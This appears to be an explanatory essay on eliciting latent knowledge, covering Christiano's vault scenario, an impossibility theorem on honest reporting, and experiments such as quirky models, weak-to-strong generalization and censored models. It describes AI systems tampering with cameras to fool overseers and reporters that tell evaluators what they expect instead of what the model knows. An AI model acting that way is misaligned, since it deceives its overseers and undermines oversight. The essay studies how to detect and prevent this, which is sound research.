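The system chooses how to operate the vault's sensors and machinery. Its predictor predicts what the camera will show for each possible sequence of actions. People judge which predicted videos look good, and the system searches for actions that lead to such videos. Some of these actions may be too complicated for people to follow. For example, they might swap the diamond for a fake that still looks fine in the video.

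The predictor has to take the swap into account to predict the video correctly, so it seems to have the information that people need. The reporter uses the predictor's internal computations to answer people's questions. Developers train the reporter on scenes where a weaker AI runs the vault, and hope it will also answer correctly about scenes that people can't follow.

Christiano and colleagues asked what this training could produce if the predictor and the people both used Bayes nets, networks of variables linked by probabilities. The predictor's net might record what is at every point in space, while a person's net records only whether the diamond is in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country. A direct translator finds the diamond in the predictor's net and converts its position into one of the person's categories. A human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted video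 to work out what a person who saw them would infer.

If people make predictable mistakes when they label the training scenes, the simulator does better than the translator because it copies the mistakes. Suppose people label 1,000 scenes and get five wrong in this way. The simulator can match all 1,000 labels, but the translator matches only 995. Correcting the five labels produces a tie, so training still doesn't favor the translator. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* compares the outcome to a coin flip.

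### Three questions

Suppose a model has learned that the brain myth is false. It also has information about a vault from which a thief has just stolen the diamond. The thief kept the video looking normal by exploiting a fact about transistors that no person knows, so even experts who study the video and the actions conclude the diamond is safe. The table shows how three kinds of model would answer.

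| Question | Direct translator | Simulator of laypeople | Simulator of experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Paris in France? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Do people use only 10% of their brains? | No | Yes | No |
| Is the diamond still in the vault? | No | Yes | Yes |

If laypeople grade the answers about Paris and the brain, the simulator of laypeople gets full marks, while the direct translator and the simulator of experts each lose a mark for rejecting the myth. If experts grade them, the simulator of laypeople loses a mark and the other two get full marks. Correcting the judges' misconception therefore rules out the simulator of laypeople but not the simulator of experts. The simulator of experts differs from the direct translator only on the question about the diamond, which nobody can grade.

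A simulator of experts could work out what a neurologist would conclude about a new patient, or what an engineer would say about a new machine. It could therefore give correct answers that appear nowhere in its training text, and still fail whenever the experts would be wrong.

### Why better judges produce better simulators

Christiano and colleagues considered several ways of improving the judges. In one, a person operates the vault, tries to fool other people and then labels the scene. Suppose the camera has 100 software flaws that a person could think of. The operator exploits flaw 9, while an observer checks only flaws 12, 17 and 90 and notices nothing. If a reporter simulates this observer, its answer won't match the operator's label. If it simulates an observer who checks all 100 flaws, its answer will match, but it will still miss an attack that relies on physics no person understands.

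Developers could also use AI assistants to teach people more science. Christiano and colleagues assumed, for the sake of argument, that these assistants are honest and work well. Even then, acquiring some knowledge by training a predictor may take fewer resources than discovering it in a form that people can understand. A future system that predicts how proteins fold might need far fewer resources than one that could also explain why. If developers can teach people only part of what the predictor has learned, a reporter can simulate people with that partial knowledge.

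A more speculative approach is to search directly for the changes to people's picture of the world that would most improve their predictions. The picture that predicts best might not include familiar things such as diamonds and robbers. People could then predict the video very well and still be unable to say whether the diamond was safe.

In each case, the better labels rule out a model that simulates the old judges but not one that simulates the new ones. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that works in the worst case, so they rejected any method for which they could describe a plausible failure. Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* acknowledges that such failures "may or may not come up in practice".

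### A formal version of the problem

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) turns the argument into a theorem. It describes a model's situation with a causal influence diagram, a network of variables in which arrows run from causes to effects. Some variables describe the world, one is the model's decision, and one is the reward, or "utility". An arrow from a variable to the decision means the model has that variable's value when it answers.

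Their main example is a model that answers questions about the weather. It receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind speed, which are observable because it has direct access to them. Sunshine is latent, meaning the model can only infer it from its effects on the measurements. The developers have the same measurements, so sunshine is latent for them too. They can reward a correct answer about the temperature, but they can't check answers about sunshine, so the diagram can have no arrow from sunshine to the reward.

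A variable can be latent for one party and observable for another. Neptune was latent for the astronomers who inferred its existence from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, until Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846. The problem of eliciting latent knowledge concerns variables that are latent for the people asking the questions.

The theorem also depends on exact meanings for three terms:

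- A model is robustly capable if it has the best possible policy, the one that maximizes its expected reward, under every change in the situation. For example, suppose that the wind gauge jams and always shows "no wind", while the developers check answers against another station. A robustly capable model that learns of the fault stops repeating the reading and infers the wind from other information.
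- An answer is truthful if it is true.
- An answer is honest if it gives the value that the model itself considers most probable.

In symbols, y is an honest answer to a question about the variable Y if

P_A(Y = y | observations) ≥ P_A(Y = y′ | observations)

for every other possible answer y′, where P_A is the probability according to the model's own picture of the world. A model that has absorbed the brain myth and answers "10%" is honest but not truthful. An answer key for misconceptions therefore measures truthfulness directly, and honesty only if the model knows better. Friedl and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the two coincide for a model that is capable enough and has enough information to identify the true answer.

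### The theorem and its proof

The judge in this framework, called the "evaluator", may be a person or an automatic check. The model gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches the evaluator's best guess and 0 if it doesn't. An "evaluation simulator" is a model that always gives the answer it predicts the evaluator would give.

Friedl and colleagues first consider an evaluator that makes predictable mistakes during training. Copying those mistakes earns more reward than correcting them, so every robustly capable model becomes an evaluation simulator. Judges who believe the brain myth would have this effect.

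The impossibility theorem covers an evaluator that makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere. Experts who write a perfect answer key for misconceptions, but can't judge every question about the vault, fit this description. In outline, the proof goes as follows:

1. Compare two goals a model might have. One is to give the most probable answer in light of everything the model observes. The other is to match the evaluator.
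2. During training the evaluator is always right, so the same answers are best for both goals.
3. In some situation outside training the evaluator is wrong, so the goals require different answers.
4. A model that pursues the goal of matching the evaluator, and does so perfectly everywhere, also gives the best possible answers throughout training.
5. A training strategy that is indifferent between models that are robustly capable in training may therefore produce this one.

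A strategy is "indifferent" between two models if, for all the developers know, it could produce either of them. The exact conclusion is that such a strategy *may* produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest model, even if all the feedback during training is correct. Friedl and colleagues summarize this by saying that no strategy based on feedback that depends only on the model's behavior can guarantee an honest model.

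The proof depends heavily on indifference. Once an evaluation simulator is among the models that do perfectly in training, it follows almost immediately that an indifferent strategy may produce it. The summary is somewhat broader than the formal result. Feedback on behavior can't distinguish two models that behave identically in training, but the training procedure might still favor one of them, for example because it is simpler. If the developers had good reason to believe it did, the strategy would no longer count as indifferent.

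Several assumptions make the problem easier than it is in reality. The people and the model divide the world into the same variables and use the same language for them, so there is no translation problem like the one in Christiano's vault. The model is never wrong about what it observes. The evaluator errs only because it lacks information, not because it has a wrong picture of the world. Without these assumptions, an honest model could fail for more reasons, so making them doesn't weaken the negative conclusion much. The framework also covers only questions about the values of variables, and the model gives each question a single answer instead of probabilities.

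The result about predictable mistakes needs further conditions. For example, the model must make a single decision that affects only its reward, and the best policy must depend on how the world works.

### What the theorem leaves open

Methods that inspect a model's internals are outside the theorem, because two models can give the same answers and compute them differently. Christiano and colleagues had already concluded in 2021 that developers probably need information beyond behavior. In a simple case, developers might find a neuron that represents whether there is a diamond in the room. They would still have to distinguish it from a neuron that represents whether a person thinks there is one, perhaps by looking at how each is connected to other neurons. The hard case is a model in which "diamond" corresponds to no simple internal feature. An interpretation might then be so complicated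 that the structure people are looking for comes from the interpretation rather than the model. And if researchers choose between interpretations by how well they match expert answers, that test again can't favor an interpretation that reports the truth over one that predicts expert judgment.

The theorem also doesn't apply if developers know that training favors direct translators. Penalizing complexity might favor the translator, which doesn't need a model of how people reason. But for a large enough predictor, the simulator could be simpler, because its complexity depends only on people, while the translator's can grow with the predictor. A language model has also already learned a great deal about what laypeople and experts say, which a simulator could reuse. Christiano and colleagues were more hopeful about penalizing computation time, because a translator can reuse inferences the predictor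 has already made, but they found possible failures there too.

Another of their proposals is to look for suspicious patterns across many answers. Suppose actions with some innocent-looking feature have a 49% chance of tampering with the camera and a 1% chance of really protecting the diamond, so the video looks fine about 50% of the time. People don't understand the feature and think each outcome has a 1% chance. When they see a good video, they therefore consider tampering and protection equally likely, and very rarely think both happened.

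| Reporter | Says there was tampering | Says the diamond is safe | Says both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 49% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Human simulator | 25% | 25% | 0.5% |

The translator's two answers are independent, since 49% of 1% is about 0.5%. If the simulator's answers were independent, it would say "both" about 6% of the time, so the shortage of such cases could reveal that it is a simulator. Researchers could check for this shortage without knowing the right answer in any particular scene. But a more sophisticated simulator might learn to reproduce the expected correlations. Christiano and colleagues suspected this would be possible, but said their argument was far from conclusive.

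The theorem rules out certainty of success but allows a high probability of it. It is consistent with a strategy that produces an honest model 99 times out of 100, and also with one that never does. Christiano and colleagues suggested training a variety of reporters and rejecting an action if any of them reports tampering. If each of five reporters had an independent 50% chance of being a simulator, the chance that all five were simulators would be about 3%. But if the same training data and methods make all of them more likely to be simulators, the real chance could be much higher.

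### Asking for a better judge than the one in training

Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, tried to use a model's ability to predict its judges. During training, they add a description of the evaluator to each prompt. When people later use the model, the prompt describes a better evaluator than any in the training data. If the model has learned how answers should change with the evaluator, it may give the answers this better evaluator would reward. Harris and colleagues present this partly as a way to elicit latent knowledge, and argue that describing the flaws in feedback is easier than removing them.

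In their first experiment, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on political answers written from strongly progressive, moderately progressive, moderately conservative and strongly conservative perspectives. They trained one version with the correct description of the perspective alongside each prompt, another with shuffled descriptions, and a third with none. At test time, the description was of an "unbiased" evaluator, which had never appeared in training. Another language model then judged whether the answers to 1,350 pairs of opposing prompts were even-handed.

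The second experiment used sums with one-digit numbers. A user proposes an answer, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has to say whether it is correct. The reward depends on the evaluator's "suggestibility" s:

| The model's verdict | The user is right | The user is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Correct" | The larger of 1 and s | s |
| "Incorrect" | 0 | 1 |

In training, s ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, which was labeled in the prompt as a suggestibility of 33% to 100%. At test time, the label was 0%. Harris and colleagues trained five models per condition for the political task and nine for the sums, and the table shows the averages.

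| Measure | No label | Shuffled labels | Correct labels | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handedness | 49.8% | 49.4% | 64.8% | 82.0% |
| False positives on sums | 47.9% | 47.6% | 21.6% | 47.4% |
| Accuracy on sums | 51.5% | 48.4% | 73.8% | 52.6% |

Correct labels helped in both tasks and shuffled labels didn't, so the benefit came from the match between descriptions and feedback, not from the extra text. But on the political task, the original model was more even-handed than any trained model, though it also refused more often. The labels limited the damage from biased training but didn't bring out an ability the original model wasn't already showing. Harris and colleagues caution that closely related models wrote the training answers and graded the results, which could have inflated the gains.

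The gain on the sums was larger but unreliable. Six of the nine models learned to follow the label, while the other three kept agreeing with the user. The step to a better judge was also smaller than it looks, because rejecting a wrong sum already earned more reward than accepting it whenever s was below 1, which was true of half the training range. The 0% label therefore required the same behavior that training had rewarded at 33%. Without a label, nothing indicated which rule applied, and accepting a wrong sum earned an average reward of 1, the same as rejecting it.

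Neither experiment involved knowledge that the judges lacked. To apply the method to the three questions, developers could train a model on answers from laypeople and experts, describe each group in the prompt, and then ask for the answers of a judge who is never wrong. The model might answer with its own best information about the diamond, or it might take the description to mean the best judges in its training data and answer as the experts would. Harris and colleagues discuss a similar objection, that a model may not take a hypothetical evaluator seriously. They expect that it will to some extent, but are unsure. Both approaches would give the same answer to the brain question, so a good score on misconceptions couldn't show which one the model had learned.

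## Which other tests come closer to knowledge no person has?

Misconceptions are useful as a proxy because experts can supply correct labels and ordinary people are firmly wrong. But the correction is usually in the model's training text, the answer key matches published expert opinion, and current assistants often have no natural gap between their knowledge and their answers. Other tests do better on some of these five points but usually do worse on another.

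### Quirky models

Experimenters can ensure a gap between what a model knows and what it answers by training it to answer wrongly in certain contexts. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight language models, with 410 million to 12 billion weights, on 12 sets of two-choice questions. They trained a separate copy of each model on each set, which produced 96 "quirky" models. If a prompt contained the name "Alice", the training label was correct. If it contained "Bob", the label followed a simple wrong rule. For sums, Bob's rule counts a result as true only if its first digit is one too high, so 37 + 15 = 62 is labelled true and 37 + 15 = 52 is labelled false.

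In the main test, they used correct labels to train a probe on the easiest quarter of the questions, with Alice in the prompt. They then applied it to the hardest quarter, with Bob in the prompt. A sum was hard if its smaller number was large, and a question about a city's hemisphere was hard if the city had few people. As in Jayabahu's game of allies and rivals, the correct answer and the model's own answer are the same in training but can differ in the test.

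Mallen and colleagues measured the share of a gap that the probe recovered:

share recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor and ceiling are both AUROCs for predicting the truth. The floor comes from a probe trained on Bob's labels, and the ceiling from a probe trained on correct labels with Alice in the prompt. The floor averaged 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87. The best type of probe averaged 0.79, recovering 75% of the gap. When the name changed but the difficulty didn't, the best type recovered 89%. These percentages are shares of the gap in AUROC, not the share of questions the probe got right.

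Probes on the middle layers usually matched the truth, while those on later layers sometimes matched Bob's answers. The researchers therefore chose the earliest layer where a probe did nearly as well as the best one on the kind of question it was trained on. This method needs no labels for Bob's hard questions, so it would also work for knowledge no person has.

Label-free probes did worse. Contrast-Consistent Search recovered 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when trained on all the questions, even though its supposed advantage is that it can train on questions nobody can label.

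Researchers can also look for signs that a model is answering unusually, without trying to recover the right answer. The researchers recorded the outputs of probes on every layer for Alice's easy questions, then measured how far the outputs for each new question departed from that pattern. This distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an AUROC of up to 0.95. On a question beyond human ability, this method could warn people not to trust an answer even if they had no better one.

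One advantage of quirky models over misconceptions is that nobody has written down the answers to most large sums, so the model has to compute them. But the fine-tuning also taught the models correct labels, which may have made the truth easier for a probe to find. Bob's errors also mostly don't resemble popular beliefs. The closest is the rule that a region's largest city is its capital, which people tend to assume. On that set, the floor was 0.89 and the ceiling 0.93, which left little gap to recover.

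### From easy questions to hard ones

The quirky models combine a false answer with a change in difficulty. Other researchers have studied the change in difficulty alone, because people could label easy questions and hope that a model trained on them would also answer harder ones correctly. An early study by Hase and colleagues in 2024 found that models trained on easy questions did almost as well on hard questions as models trained on hard ones.

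Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, found much weaker transfer. They estimated difficulty from the published results of thousands of language models on six benchmarks, using a formula from educational testing:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

Here θ is a model's ability and β is a question's difficulty. A model has a 50% chance on a question whose difficulty equals its ability, and a 73% chance on one that is a point easier. Kordi and colleagues divided each benchmark into ten levels of difficulty, fine-tuned models on one level and tested them on the others. As the difference in difficulty grew, training helped less, and some models ended up worse than before the fine-tuning.

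The training method may explain part of this. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained models on small planning problems and tested them on larger ones. Every method helped except plain supervised fine-tuning, which Kordi and colleagues used. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own successful attempts, helped most. But when the same procedure appeared in a different representation, training barely helped or made results worse. A model's superhuman knowledge might differ in form as well as difficulty from what people can label.

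Kordi and colleagues also found that the questions people consider hard are often not the ones that are hard for models. For example, the number of reasoning steps in a math problem correlated with difficulty for models at 0.49 on one benchmark and −0.08 on another. They see this as a reason to avoid human ratings of difficulty. For eliciting superhuman knowledge, though, human difficulty is what matters, because people can't reliably label questions they can't answer. Some of those questions might be easy for a model, and then the method would only need to get the model to report an answer it already has.

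### Weak teachers and strong students

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a small model stands in for human labelers and teaches a larger one. The researchers also train a copy of the larger model on correct labels to see how well it could do. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 70% and the copy 80%, the student has recovered half the gap between the teacher and the copy.

When a model about as capable as GPT-2 taught GPT-4, the student typically recovered about half of the gap on 22 language benchmarks. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest teachers and over 40% when teacher and student were closer in size. Students did worst at predicting which reply a person would prefer, the task most relevant to training assistants, where they usually recovered about 10%.

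A simple change to the training rewarded the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the teacher's labels. On the language benchmarks, this raised the median share recovered from about 25% to nearly 80% with the weakest teacher and the strongest student. But rewarding confidence helps only if the student's own predictions are better than the teacher's labels. If the student already confidently predicted that the brain myth was true, the training would reinforce that error.

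The paper lists ways its experiment differs from the target. Besides the leakage of human knowledge through the training text, its main concern is "imitation saliency". A model trained on human text is good at predicting what people will say, so it could easily learn to copy human mistakes. The strong models in the experiment had no such practice at predicting small models, and larger students copied fewer of their teacher's mistakes than smaller students did. The paper therefore warns that its results may be too optimistic. It also notes that future models may learn in ways that today's models don't.

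Misconceptions are the better test of imitation, because they are human mistakes that appear many times in the model's training data. The paper suggests checking its results with real people as weak teachers, such as third graders. A survey of adults who believe the brain myth would serve a similar purpose and supply labels with the relevant kind of error.

Later work raised scores more than it made the tests resemble humans supervising a more capable model. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) lets the strong model decide when it needs the weak labels, but acknowledges that its two models differ only in size, whereas future models may also differ in reasoning and planning. *Trust Functions* (2026) uses a teacher's internal activations to predict which of the teacher's labels are correct, and trains the student only on those. On world knowledge, quantitative reasoning and strategy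 games, this matched training on correct labels and sometimes beat it. However, the predictor presumably has to learn from labels that someone has checked. If every human judge of a question makes the same mistake, the labels the predictor rates most trustworthy may be wrong.

AI systems have also worked on this task. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that two of the company's researchers spent seven days improving four existing methods and recovered 23% of the performance gap between two small open models. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, nine instances of Claude Opus 4.6 with access to an evaluation server beat the human team, but the gain vanished in production. Anthropic says the main bottleneck is now designing metrics that such systems can improve without overfitting. No server could score attempts to elicit superhuman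 knowledge, because it would need answers that no person has.

### Laypeople who supervise and experts who score

In a sandwiching experiment, the weak supervisors are people, and experts score the results. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), for example, a non-expert wants software but can't fully specify it or check the outcome, and an expert judges how closely the model's plan matches what the non-expert wanted.

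In the first results, reported in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight*, people who could chat with a model answered questions better than the model alone or people without it. *Confirmation bias* (2025) tested whether this advantage holds with a stronger model, in subjects where the participants were unlikely to know anything the model didn't. Neither consulting the model nor the other simple strategies gave an overall advantage. According to the paper, there was no known published test in which a more elaborate procedure had helped human judges more than talking to a modern frontier model.

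One such procedure is debate, in which two models argue for different answers before a judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) supports the idea that debate helps a weaker judge produce better labels for training a stronger model. But it cites a comparison of four oversight games, including debate, in which all four succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger.

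Experts also become less reliable as questions get harder. For *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had two clinicians answer each of 319 medical exam questions. They could search the internet and spent a median of 29 minutes on each question. On 97 questions, about 30%, neither clinician gave the answer in the key. The researchers couldn't tell whether the clinicians were wrong, the key was wrong, or medical practice differed between countries, so they marked these questions as unreliable. The researchers had chosen 80% of the questions because GPT-4 disagreed with the key, which makes faulty keys more likely. Still, questions near the limit of expert knowledge are the most relevant to eliciting knowledge no person has, and their labels are the least reliable.

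Experts who don't know the right answer may still know that some answers are wrong. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) uses this to evaluate models without an answer key. Suppose each question has four options, and an expert rules out one of the three wrong ones at random. When a model answers wrongly, it will pick the ruled-out option about a third of the time. If it picks that option on 10% of all questions, it is wrong on about 30% of them, so its accuracy is about 70%.

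This test comes closer to knowledge no person has than a test with a full answer key does, but it works only if experts never rule out the truth. In the earlier example of the thief who exploits an unknown fact about transistors, engineers studying the video would confidently rule out the true answer, that the diamond is gone.

### Gaps that ordinary training produces

Experimenters create the gap between a quirky model's knowledge and its answers. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a gap that developers had already created. Models from Chinese companies often refuse to discuss politically sensitive subjects, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, or make false statements about them. The models occasionally answer correctly, which shows that they have at least some of the information.

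The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 generate 960 questions. They kept 100 that a censored model tended to answer inaccurately, and used 90 of these as the test. An uncensored model supplied more than 1,500 facts as an answer key. Several methods made the censored models more truthful. One method put 16 of a model's own correct answers to TruthfulQA questions in the prompt, so examples about misconceptions helped bring out facts on a different subject. No method removed all the false answers. When the researchers asked a censored model to classify its own answers as true or false, it did almost as well as an uncensored one. That is good news for detecting this kind of falsehood, but it also means the knowledge was not hidden very deeply. The answers are also in the training text, and many people know them.

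Another test is whether a model will report what it can infer about the person it is talking to. It may be able to guess from a blog post whether a man or a woman wrote it, but reply that it has no access to personal information. The bloggers stated their gender, so the guesses can be checked. Wen and colleagues found that a model can outperform people at this task with internal coherence maximization. People are mostly undecided about the answers rather than wrong, and no reference work lists them.

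A 2026 experiment trained models on examples of this gap. Qwen 2.5 32B, a mid-sized open model, had to reason about 400 blog posts and commit to an answer about each, and it got 29% wrong. The experimenters fine-tuned models on either the correct answers or false ones, then tested whether the false ones made a model less honest elsewhere, including on the questions from Casademunt and colleagues. In most versions of the experiment, true and false answers had nearly the same effect. Training a model on answers that contradict what it knows therefore doesn't seem, by itself, to make it generally dishonest. The experiment did not test a method for closing the gap.

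The experiment also shows how hard it is to establish that a natural gap exists. Models asked to compare two posts identify the writers correctly at most about 80% of the time, so many of the 29% wrong answers may simply be mistakes. To find clearer cases, the experimenters selected 34 answers that were persuasive but wrong. A probe on the model's activations from before it began to reason recovered the correct gender in 74% of them. If men and women were equally common, guessing would do that well only about 0.5% of the time.

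So the activations contained information that the model's answers contradicted. But the comparison favors the probe, because it covers only posts that the model got wrong, and only the probe was trained on the bloggers' stated gender.

### Answers that arrive later

In all these tests, someone already knows the correct answer when the model responds. Researchers could instead record a model's answer that nobody can check yet and wait until someone can. The training text couldn't contain the correct answer, experts couldn't have published it, and nobody could use an answer key to pick the layer, the sign or the best of 20 probes.

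Forecasts are the simplest case. A researcher asks people and a model to forecast events in the coming year, and uses a probe to compute separate probabilities from the model's activations. If the probe only recovers what people expect, it should score about as well as the human forecast, but it should score better if it recovers the model's own estimate and that estimate is more accurate. A common score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with the outcome coded as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

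Suppose people give each event in a set a 50% chance, the model's own estimate is 70%, and 70% of the events happen. People then average a score of 0.25 and the model 0.21, where lower is better. Because luck affects each result, the researcher needs about 84 independent events for this difference to be twice its standard error. But even a perfect method would recover only the model's probability, because the model has no knowledge of the outcomes either. Forecasts therefore test whether a method can extract a well-founded estimate, which is a weaker form of knowledge than knowing whether the diamond is in the vault.

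Games offer firmer answers, because computers have worked out the exact result of every chess position with only a few pieces left. Researchers could select the positions that strong human players misjudge. Expert opinion on these positions differs from the truth, so the test would show which of the two a probe reads. No set of misconceptions with published answers can show this.

It is hard to find a model that has learned the result and can also connect it to a sentence. Christiano expected game-playing systems to be a hard test for this reason, and a language model may not play well enough to have anything to elicit. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* tests models on chess puzzles, but it compares the students with weaker models rather than human experts, so it doesn't show whether language models play well enough.

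Researchers could also train a model only on text from before a certain date and ask it about errors that experts later corrected. Text up to 1840 would include doctors' claims that bad air spreads cholera, as well as reports of where and how people fell ill. A model might infer from the reports that the doctors were wrong. This differs from asking a modern model to play a Victorian doctor, because the modern model was trained on text that includes the correction.

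Such a test would include the 40 false beliefs missing from the earlier dataset of misconceptions, since experts at the time still held them. But a preface or footnote added later to an old book could reveal the answer. There may also be too little old text to train a capable model, so if a method fails to find the truth about cholera, the researcher won't know whether the method missed it or the model never worked it out.

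Machine-checked proofs can be tested without a long wait for events. A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language, so it can confirm a result that no mathematician knew. If a model solves an open problem this way, its proof is correct even if every expert expected the opposite result. People still have to make sure that the formal statement means what they intended.

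However, if a model outputs a proof, researchers no longer need to elicit its knowledge of the result. To test elicitation this way, a researcher would have to use a probe to classify conjectures as true or false, save the answers, and wait for proofs or disproofs. Only the conjectures that someone settles would count, and these may be the easier ones. The result would provide little evidence about truths that a model represents but can't prove.

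The table compares the tests on the five points. The entries for the four kinds of later answer describe what a carefully designed experiment could achieve.

| Test | Correct labels? | Answer in the training text? | Natural gap? | Truth separated from expert opinion? | Are people wrong or undecided? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular misconceptions | Yes | Usually | In some base models | No | Most are wrong, experts are right |
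| Quirky models | Yes | Often for facts, rarely for sums | No | No | Neither, in most cases |
| Easy to hard | Yes | Often | Not required | No | Varies, but experts are right |
| Weak to strong | Yes | Often | No | No | Neither, the weak model is wrong |
| Lay supervision | Yes, but less reliable on hard questions | Often | Not required | No | Laypeople may be either |
| Censored subjects | Yes, from another model | Yes | Yes | No | Many people know the answer |
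| Gender of a blogger | Yes | Probably not directly | Yes, but hard to establish | Partly, since no experts have published answers | Mostly undecided |
| Forecasts | Later | No | Possible | Yes | Either |
| Solved game positions | Yes | Possibly | Possible | Yes, where experts misjudge them | Either |
| Models trained on old text | Yes | No, if the dates are right | Yes | Yes | Experts of the time were either |
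| Machine-checked proofs | Later | No | Only if the model withholds its answer | Yes | Either |
| Superhuman knowledge | No | No | Unknown | Essential | Either |

### What a later check can't reach

Testing a probe against answers found later can rule out that it reads today's expert opinion. But the probe, or a model trained on such answers, might predict what the eventual check will show instead of what is true. The two are the same on every question where the check is accurate, so those questions can't be used to distinguish them.

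Suppose researchers ask models to forecast whether companies will make a profit, and score the forecasts against the companies' published accounts. One model predicts whether a company will actually make a profit, and another predicts whether its accounts will show one. If all the accounts are accurate, both models get the same score. Their answers differ only when a company hides a loss so well that no auditor finds it, and then the researchers would mark the correct answer wrong.

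Exact checks, such as those for chess endgames and formal proofs, don't make this kind of mistake. But they exist only for questions that a computer can settle, and a method that works on those may not work on other questions, such as whether a person has tampered with a vault.

The same limit applies to the diamond. If a jeweler will examine it next year and can recognize a fake, researchers can record the model's answer today and score it after the examination. A model that predicts the jeweler's verdict will score as well as one that reports the truth. If the fake is good enough to fool every jeweler, the two models will give different answers, and no later check will show which one was right.
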